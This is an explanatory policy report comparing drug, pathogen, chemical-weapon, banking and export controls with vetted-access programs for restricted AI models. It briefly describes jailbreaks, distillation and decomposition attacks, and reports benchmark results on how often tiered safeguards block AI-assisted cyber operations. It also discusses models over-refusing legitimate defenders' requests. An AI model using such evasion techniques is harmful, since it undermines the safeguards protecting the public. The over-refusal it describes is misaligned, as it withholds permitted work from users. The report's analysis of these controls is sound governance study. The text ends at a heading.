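# Controlled access to dual-use capabilities: what drug, pathogen, export, banking and software rules show about access to AI models

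## What controlled access means and which regimes are compared

Controlled access means that people can obtain something useful but dangerous only after a responsible person or office approves. Pharmacists dispense morphine only with a prescription, and American laboratories must register before they keep anthrax. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly restrict their models' most dangerous capabilities, mainly in biology and hacking, to vetted users.

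These things are all dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities, materials or tools that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gene therapy, which relies on knowledge that can also be used to engineer a pathogen. In computer security, the usual example is the proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw in other software. Such programs are written both by defenders who want the flaw fixed and by attackers who want to break in. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers have, therefore suggests that developers might block requests for these exploits for most users and allow them for authorized ones. American export law uses "dual-use" more narrowly, for items with both military and civilian applications, as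 Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. The broader definition also covers painkillers and bank accounts.

Banning a dual-use capability would be simpler than controlling access to it, but a ban would also prevent beneficial uses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about chemistry and biology, where the techniques for designing medicines and industrial chemicals can also support harmful applications, and where broad suppression could impede medicine and defensive research. Preserving the beneficial uses while restricting the harmful ones therefore requires someone to decide which users get access.

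### The working vocabulary

The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether an applicant gets the controlled thing. A doctor is the gatekeeper for morphine, and an AI developer for its own restricted model. Gatekeepers differ a great deal in how much they know about applicants. A doctor has examined the patient, while a developer may have seen only an email address and a credit card.

Leakage is any route by which an unauthorized person gets the controlled capability, such as a vetted researcher's stolen password or a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. Diversion is leakage that starts from lawful supply, as when a patient sells pills that a doctor properly prescribed. Diversion has its own term because it needs a different remedy. Better locks help prevent pharmacy burglaries, but they don't stop patients from selling pills they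 obtained legally.

Substitution occurs when users switch to a less controlled or uncontrolled alternative because their first source is restricted. For example, a person turned away by one AI service might download a different model and run it at home. The restriction may then have prevented nothing, even though there was no leak.

User burden is the money, time and privacy that legitimate users lose because of the controls, along with the delays and wrongful refusals they face. Examples include a virologist waiting three weeks for approval and a model refusing to answer a student's harmless question about vaccines.

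Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. For example, a rival company might send a model many questions and train its own model on the answers. Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), lists distillation among the ways a bad actor might recreate a model without breaking in. Shah, Irpan and colleagues add that the original model's refusals might keep the dangerous abilities, in particular, out of the copy.

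### Structured access

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the options for releasing a model as a spectrum. At the closed end are models used only inside the company. Next are models that outsiders can use through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and then models that customers can also fine-tune, or train further on their own data. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the file. At the open end, the developer also releases the training code and data and places no restrictions on use. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the code and data.

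The middle of this spectrum is called structured access, a term from Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance. It means letting people use an AI model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes developers allowing "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems. A model offered this way is a hosted model, which runs on the servers of the provider or its partners and which users reach over a network.

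*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post for the research organization GovAI, describes the dilemma Shevlane was trying to resolve. A developer that publishes a model helps researchers and users but often cannot know what people then do with it or stop them. If the developer withholds the model, outsiders cannot study its dangers and the benefits go unused. The post gives GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API, as an example of a way out. Researchers could test it, and companies could build products on it with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's rules excluded certain applications, including targeted political advertising. Because every request passed through its servers, OpenAI could watch for violations and cut off violators.

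*Structured access* distinguishes two kinds of control that such an arrangement needs. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system, or building another like it, to escape the use controls. A rule against writing malware does little if the user can remove it. This is the main reason for hosting the system on a server the user does not control, since users can tamper with programs on their own machines.

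Hosting also lets a developer change or withdraw a model after releasing it. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the risks of open-weight release, the developer of a hosted model can update the model's safety filters, revoke access or shut the system down. The developer can't do any of this to copies that other people have already downloaded. Shevlane connects this ability to reverse a release with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them.

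A developer can also offer different users different terms. An access tier is a level of permission with its own entry requirements and allowed uses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers. The first lets people use deliberately limited models anonymously for learning. The second requires registration and proof of identity for more capable models. The third requires vetting of organizations and their purposes for access to frontier models.

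A persistent objection to controlled access is that it concentrates power. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, and also that broad access may speed the discovery of countermeasures, but they doubt that openness favors defenders against biological risks. Shevlane saw the problem in his own example, GPT-3, where OpenAI alone decided which uses to permit. He suggested that a neutral third party, or eventually a government, might decide instead. He also wanted outside researchers to get deeper access than paying customers, through special logins or copies of the model from earlier in its training, but he left open how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose before an attacker could steal the model. Concentrated power is a serious concern when one company writes the rules, sells the access and judges violations, but most of the older regimes divide those jobs.

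### Six precedents

**Scheduled chemicals.** The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules. Member governments must ensure that firms on their territory use these chemicals only for permitted purposes. Firms must declare what they make above set quantities and admit international inspectors, and a firm that breaks the rules faces prosecution at home. A government that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a site on the other's territory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) includes challenge inspections among the partial models for governing AI in biology.

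The copyright owner controls access to **licensed software**. Customers usually only have to pay and click to accept the license terms. They then get either a key that unlocks a copy on their own computer or a login to a copy on the owner's servers. If the owner finds a breach of the terms, it can disable the key or login, and it can sue.

**Bank accounts.** American law requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the true identity of every customer. According to Shah and colleagues, the applicant produces a government identity document, the bank checks the name against lists of known or suspected terrorists, and riskier customers must disclose more, such as who really owns a company. This process is called know-your-customer (KYC), and it includes monitoring the account after it is opened. Banks report anomalies to the government, and it is a crime for a customer to split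 up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

**Select agents** are pathogens and toxins that the US government has listed as severe threats to people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program. A laboratory must register and show that it can keep the agents safely and securely, and the people who will handle them must pass an FBI background check. Violations can lead to loss of registration, fines or prison.

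The state lets doctors and other licensed prescribers decide who can get **prescription drugs**. They judge from a patient's symptoms and medical history whether the patient needs the drug. In the United States, they must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe opioids and other drugs that can be abused. Those who prescribe these drugs without a medical reason can lose their registration and medical license, and may go to prison.

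**Exports.** A company that needs a license to send a dual-use item abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. The company must state what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Violators risk fines and prison, and BIS can bar them from exporting. Other countries have similar offices, and the countries in the Australia Group harmonize their controls on goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons.

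### Material, service and information

People who argue about access to AI often don't distinguish between controlling materials, services and information. A material is a physical thing that its owner can count and lock up. A service is something a provider must perform again for each use, so the provider can stop providing it. Information is anything a person can copy and keep, so a provider cannot take it back after releasing it.

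Legislators have trouble with the boundaries too. The American arms export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) include technical data in the definition of a "defense article", even though they have separate entries for "defense article", "defense service" and "technical data" that seem to follow the same division. Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?* reproduces the definition.

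The confusion has had practical consequences for computer chips. BIS has issued opinions since 2009 that treat cloud services as outside its export controls, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in a third country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. That month BIS issued its own rule, which still licenses shipments of chips but bases the requirement on the computing service they will support. A company needs a license for certain shipments of advanced chips if it knows they will support a data center that offers significant computing access to firms headquartered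 in Macau or a group of restricted countries, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

An AI system involves all three objects. The chips are material, the weights are information, and a hosted model is a service. The model's answers become information once they reach the user, so closing an account ends the service but does not retract the answers the user has already received.

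Structured access is an attempt to move software from the category of information to the category of tools. The developer could hand the software over, but instead lets people use it remotely. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a similar approach for hazardous pathogen data, which would be kept in trusted research environments, closed computing systems where approved researchers log in and run their analyses. Staff check what leaves these systems, and the paper recommends checking for dangerous genetic sequences and laboratory protocols as well as private data.

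The precedents cover materials, information and services. Scheduled chemicals, prescription drugs and select agents are materials, though pathogens fit less neatly because a laboratory can grow more from a single vial. A bank account is a service. Software can be information on a customer's disk or a service behind a login, and export controls cover goods, software and technology. A method that relies on counting pills will carry over to a hosted model only if the developer has something else to count.

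### Three questions for every regime

We can compare these very different regimes by asking how each one enforces its rules, how the things it controls leak, and what burden it places on honest users.

One way access regimes differ is in when they check users. A select agent laboratory faces its hardest check before it receives anything, whereas a bank keeps checking for as long as the account is open. Shah and colleagues propose that AI developers do both, with applicants first stating their intended use and the developer then comparing their queries against it. The weak point is that verifying an applicant's identity does not show what they will later try to do. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for what AI models should refuse in biology, lists this gap between identity and intent among the obstacles to giving verified researchers wider access.

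It is useful to identify how leakage happens before measuring how much there is, because different routes need different controls. Two laboratory colleagues who share a login, a rival who distills a model and a stranger who uses a jailbreak all bypass access controls, but a stricter identity check would do little to stop the jailbreak. Substitution should be considered alongside leakage because it is the factor most likely to make a regime look more effective than it is. A fall in access requests can mean that bad actors have given up or that they have found another supplier.

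The burden on honest users is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a researcher who abandons an application causes no incident to investigate. Part of the burden is false denial, the refusal or removal of a legitimate user. More of it is friction, such as the slower responses, loss of privacy and nuisance of identity checks that Shah and colleagues mention. They also describe how a detector that catches more misuse tends to flag more harmless requests, a trade-off every gatekeeper faces. Once the burden is heavy enough, honest users also leave for suppliers who check less or not at all.

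## How AI developers decide who may use restricted models

A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies may both ask an AI model which features of the virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this example to argue that a filter that checks only the request has to treat both people alike, so it will either refuse the researcher (an over-refusal) or help the attacker (an under-refusal). Attackers can exploit under-refusals by splitting a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions, a tactic called a decomposition attack.

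Wybitul proposes that developers verify who is asking. The developer would sort a model's answers into categories by risk and attach a check to each category. In his example, basic biology stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If the user lacks the credentials for an answer's category, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock it. If the system is unsure of the category, it might answer but log the exchange more closely.

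OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, now run programs that work somewhat like this. Most of them concern computer security, where models had often refused many defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### The programs

OpenAI began with a light check. In 2025 it started asking for a government ID from organizations that wanted certain capabilities through its API, and each ID could be used to verify only one organization every 90 days. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that OpenAI was already screening new accounts against sanctions lists with help from Persona, an identity-checking company.

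In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces refusals on security work for people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of the problem Wybitul describes. In August the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels for members*.

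Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). About 50 organizations took part at first, and Anthropic added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic seems to have given a lot of weight to what the organizations protected when choosing them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

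On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to less capable models. The merged program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for a model that only a few dozen organizations could use in April, though with more safeguards.

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-sciences research. Only organizations can apply, although laboratories at American universities have their own route, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate program for organizations that want to use the company's general models for biological work.

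| Tier | Who may apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, organizations, governments | Fewer refusals on defensive work, on some general models |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus specialized cyber models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
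| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Rosalind Discovery (OpenAI) | Organizations | Literature review, data analysis, experiment planning |
| Rosalind Research (OpenAI) | Organizations | Frontier biological work with the most capable Rosalind models |

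### From application to withdrawal

Applicants first prove who they are. OpenAI checks individuals through Persona, using a government identity document, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks for a physical photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Companies applying for access supply their legal name, address and registration number.

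Applicants must next show evidence of their profession, and this is where the tiers differ most. Defense Access requires little beyond a description of the applicant's security work. For Red Team Access, a firm that sells penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems) must show evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Much of the vetting therefore relies on accreditation bodies that were assessing security testers before these programs existed, as Wybitul recommended.

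Applicants also state what they will use the model for. Approval normally covers work on the applicant's own systems, because the developer has not vetted the applicant's customers. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service a firm offers to clients. The firm's staff may use Claude and give the client a finished report, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to use Daybreak or GPT-Rosalind through an approved member's product, although it has a separate partner program for outward-facing security work.

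When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It warns that passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. In October Anthropic published reasons for turning an organization away, including a risk that the capabilities would be diverted, a risk that someone could compel the organization to give access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Anthropic and the US government together review every new organization that wants Specialized Access, its top tier.

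Approved accounts are attractive to thieves. Researchers have found what appeared to be stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026). OpenAI therefore requires individual members to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal through a fake login page than a password. It moved the deadline for existing members from September 1 to October 1. New applicants must set up the hardware key before starting the identity check. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher tiers and will extend this to Defense Access on December 15. These keys protect against theft, but an approved member can still lend one to someone else.

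Developers continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and its staff review requests flagged by automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support that human review, so most Bedrock customers can't use the program there. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier. At OpenAI, an administrator must enable reduced refusals, and users of its coding tool Codex must also switch them on. OpenAI monitors GPT-Rosalind's lower Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, which suggests that it uses monitoring to make up for a lighter review before approval.

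Developers can withdraw access for misconduct or for a lapse in security. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, individuals who turn off the required login protection can lose approval and have to verify their identity again. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so the penalty is much milder than a ban.

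### What each tier lets through

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 under each tier's safeguards, with five attempts at each of 10 challenges, for a total of 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that without program access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

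ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a baseline success rate of 67.6 percent without safeguards, practically the same as the 68 percent with Red Team Access. On these tasks, then, the safeguards do not hinder someone who has Red Team Access, and protection depends on vetting, login security and monitoring. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic still blocks some actions in this tier in real time, such as deploying ransomware.

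Defense Access leaves a smaller residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when the safeguards work as designed. The model succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, or 8 percent, roughly an eighth of the unrestricted rate. Even if the 50 trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent, and five attempts at the same challenge are probably not independent. Attackers can also try again, and at 8 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success, although a run of blocked requests might well draw a reviewer's attention. Every Defense Access trial that escaped a block succeeded, so only the safeguards stopped the model in this tier.

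These results don't show who would be approved for access, because Anthropic assigned the tiers for the test. Nobody had to pass a review with a forged certificate, or with a genuine one and bad intentions. A developer could learn more about its admissions by submitting false applications and counting how many it approved. The results also don't show how often Defense Access blocks the malware analysis it is supposed to permit, since the benchmark consists of attacks. Anthropic warns members that such blocks still happen.

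### What applicants pay

The most visible drawback is the wait. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but by early December Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic sets no target for Specialized Access. An organization that qualifies for a lower tier can use that tier while it waits.

Delayed access matters more when the withheld tool works well. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to ETV Bharat. The number comes from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, fewer than half of whom shared how many flaws they had patched. It is therefore better evidence of what defenders can find than of how much safer they became, but it gives some idea of what defenders outside the program were missing.

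Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, but unlike companies, they cannot apply as individuals for either developer's higher tiers, however good their record. This fits poorly with OpenAI's position in April, when its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). One reason for the exclusion is that an organization can supply managed devices, background checks and a named person who authorizes each test, while a self-employed tester may be equally honest but has fewer ways to prove it.

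Data retention is also a drawback, especially for firms that handle confidential material. Anthropic allows exemptions for organizations that already have one for its most capable models, and it is developing a system that will let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. Wybitul points out that tying real identities to sensitive requests creates a wider privacy risk, because someone could leak the resulting records or use them for surveillance.

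Approved users can also lose access by mistake, as several OpenAI members did in August 2026. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one of them describes losing access without warning after more than a month. By this account, OpenAI's support staff confirmed a technical fault and told the user to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and the staff then said they could neither reset the verification nor restore the earlier result.

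OpenAI later apologized and said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from affected accounts. This does not make clear whether the fault had wrongly excluded people or wrongly admitted them. If it had admitted them, some of the removals may have been correct. An honest member could not find out which had happened to them, because OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind a verification decision. They cannot override the decision either. Anthropic has said it also expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, but it lets them reapply after seven days with stronger evidence.

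Login rules can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Another member reports in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that their work account was not eligible for the required login protection. OpenAI's support staff suggested using a personal email address, but the identity check on the new account then failed.

### Identity and intent

Wybitul expects verification to reduce both kinds of error. His case is stronger for over-refusals. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal, and some gain access. He argues that this need not reduce safety, provided the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. His argument depends heavily on that condition, and he offers no test of it.

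Reducing under-refusals is harder because it means restricting answers that anyone can get today. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5 percent wrongly refused by a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. But the 0.85 percent is an average over all users, and most of the affected queries would come from biologists. Developers have been reluctant to require verification for everyday security work. Without requiring it, Anthropic's general models still look for vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns, though a model has little means of checking who owns the code.

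Wybitul's argument depends on who is asking and why, but his checks mostly establish who. He partly acknowledges this, saying that identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, would mainly leave a trail for investigators and deter people who fear being traced. Professional certificates add evidence of training and of a career to lose. Neither kind of check would catch a penetration tester who is honest when applying and takes a criminal's money a year later. Verification is still worth having because it can lower the share of attackers among the people who get sensitive answers, but Wybitul overstates the case when he says in his title that access controls "will solve" the dilemma.

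The developers' own rules suggest that they see it this way too. According to OpenAI, an individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but gets the same treatment as any other user on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The person's identity and stated purpose are the same in both cases, but they could presumably do more damage with Astra if OpenAI has misjudged them.

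## Choosing what to control: chemical schedules and precursors

Every access regime starts with a decision about what to control, such as OpenAI's decision to put stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Sol. Chemical regulators find this decision hard because most poisons have legitimate uses and almost any chemical plant stores something that could kill people. Their two basic methods are to list the chemicals they want to watch and to forbid harmful purposes, whichever chemical is involved.

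### The three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two methods. It lists chemicals in three schedules, and the *Annex on Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, gives the criteria for placing a chemical in each. The criteria weigh a chemical's danger as a weapon against its legitimate use.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or could readily become weapons, and that have little or no peaceful use. The nerve agent sarin is one. Schedule 2 chemicals also pose a significant risk but have some peaceful uses, though industry doesn't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may need in bulk. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3, the least restrictive, because manufacturers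 now use it to make plastics.

Quantity thresholds then determine which sites must file declarations and which ones inspectors routinely visit.

| Category | Declaration required above (per site, per year) | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | 100 grams | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
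| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The rules also differ in which activities trigger a declaration. A site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produces, processes or consumes enough of it. This test covers three calendar years as well as the site's plans, according to India's National Authority CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. For Schedule 3, only production counts. British sites that expect to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare the planned production in advance, according to the UK National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025).

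These thresholds reduce the burden on small users. A university laboratory that makes a few grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research declares nothing to the OPCW, although the treaty caps each country's total stock of such chemicals at one tonne. The drawback is that a plant making 50 tonnes of phosgene a year, far more than a terrorist would need, files a form but gets no routine inspection. The thresholds are mainly useful for catching governments that want an arsenal.

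### The general purpose criterion

The OPCW's annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department, lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

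Two cases from 2018 show why the treaty needs the general purpose criterion. No schedule lists chlorine, because cities everywhere use it to clean drinking water. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib, and the criterion made that a violation. In the English city of Salisbury, attackers used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which the schedules did not cover at the time, so a treaty that consisted only of lists would not have prohibited it. Member governments agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in 2020.

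A purpose test has no such gaps, but it is much harder to enforce, because weighing a drum of phosgene doesn't show what its owner intends to do with it. In practice, inspectors can compare the quantity a firm holds with its stated purpose, and question a firm that claims to make ink but holds fifty times what its presses could use. They can also investigate after an attack. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists investigations of alleged use among the OPCW's tasks, along with routine and challenge inspections.

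The list makes up for some of this weakness. A factory manager and an inspector can both check whether a chemical is in a schedule and whether output passed 30 tonnes, without guessing anyone's intentions. If the treaty had only a purpose test, dishonest firms would report nothing, and even honest ones would not know what to report. The schedules direct inspectors to the places where violations are most likely, and the general purpose criterion applies everywhere else.

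### American precursor lists

American drug law also uses lists, but it sorts chemicals mainly by their role in making illegal drugs. List I contains the more important ingredients, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also decongestants. List II contains more ordinary supplies, such as the solvent acetone. Companies that distribute List I chemicals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Companies that handle only List II chemicals generally don't, but they must keep records of large sales and report suspicious ones. The DEA also sets annual quotas for making and importing ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to a Federal Register notice for 2026.

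A purpose test supports these lists too. Federal law makes it a crime to possess any chemical, listed or not, while knowing or having good reason to believe that someone will use it to make an illegal drug.

The early history of List I shows that a list can include the right chemical and still be too narrow. A 1988 law required records for bulk ephedrine but exempted ephedrine tablets, which pharmacies sold without a prescription. Illegal drug makers switched to tablets. One mail-order distributor in Pittsburgh diverted more than 9,000 pounds of them to a criminal organization in southern California, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Congress ended the exemption with a law that took effect in April 1994, but only for tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine. Police soon began finding pseudoephedrine and combination tablets in illegal laboratories, as DEA's *Combination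 Ephedrine And Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* describes.

### The 1995 shutdown

The new law also let the DEA refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used this event to measure what happens when a control suddenly removes much of an illegal drug's supply.

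It is usually hard to tell whether enforcement, demand or something else has changed a drug's price. Here the cause was known and abrupt, so Dobkin and Nicosia could compare outcomes before and after it. They used Californian data, as The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* notes. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half and admissions for treatment by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

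Most of the effect was temporary. The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests took longer but approached their old levels within eighteen months.

Coincidence seems an unlikely explanation for the before-and-after difference, because so many measures moved sharply at the same time and then returned. It is harder to say whether the result counts as a success. Halving hospital admissions, even for part of a year, is a large benefit from closing only two companies. But within eighteen months drug makers had replaced most of what they had lost, although the law was still in force. The shutdown probably had such a large effect because the supply was so concentrated. Closing two of fifty small suppliers would presumably have done much less.

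Listing the tablets gave the DEA power over distributors, but listing alone was not enough. Purity collapsed only when the agency used that power to close the two suppliers, a year after the tablets came under control.

### New precursors and foreign producers

Later American laws limited how much cold medicine each customer could buy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that such state laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. By then, producers in Mexico who used other precursors had overtaken American ones, and by 2010 most of the methamphetamine available in the United States was no longer made from cold medicine, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*.

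The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes the same shift in its World Drug Report for 2026. Tighter controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine helped push producers towards other chemicals, and from the 2010s they increasingly chose ones outside international control (La Razón, 2026, *Se multiplica 25 veces atención por daños de metanfetamina aquí*). Stricter controls reduced trafficking in the newer precursors between 2020 and 2024. Mexican laboratories responded by reusing chemical waste, and methamphetamine in the United States stayed near 95 percent pure (Cortez, 2026, *ONU identifica a México como principal origen de la metanfetamina en Norteamérica*), which is at least as pure as it was before the 1995 shutdown.

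This history shows that supply can recover from abroad even as the count of closed laboratories improves. It doesn't prove that the controls were useless, because nobody knows how much methamphetamine Americans would have used without them. Controls can also change who produces the drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organized crime became more involved in the Czech Republic, where small-scale producers had dominated, after the country regulated precursors. It found no clear improvement in public health.

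Regulators now face designer precursors, which are chemicals that producers choose or create because they are close to a listed chemical but not on the list. Many have no known legitimate use, so controlling them would cost honest companies almost nothing, but it is difficult to do quickly enough. The European Union's drugs agency assessed nine precursors in 2025, but the resulting controls applied only from September 18, 2026, according to EUDA (2026). Global Times' *China adds two drug precursor chemicals to export-control list* (2026) reports that China added 13 fentanyl precursors to its export controls for the United States, Mexico and Canada in November 2025, three more in May 2026 and another two in September. Exporters need no permit under these rules to send the same 18 chemicals to most other countries, so shipments could still reach the three countries indirectly.

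One remedy is to list whole families of chemicals. Governments did this in 2024, when they placed 16 stimulant precursors, most of them closely related, under international control along with two fentanyl precursors. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, had recommended the change (INCB, 2025). The chemical weapons schedules also list families, and some entries cover every combination of certain chemical groups, including compounds nobody has made yet. A family entry stays useful longer than a single name, but it may also cover a harmless chemical that some company needs.

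The Board also gives governments a separate list of possible substitutes for controlled chemicals and runs a voluntary system for exchanging information about shipments of uncontrolled ones, as INCB describes. Adding a chemical to a watchlist like this does not require anyone to get a permit, so regulators can do it quickly and on weaker evidence.

### When the legal basis expires

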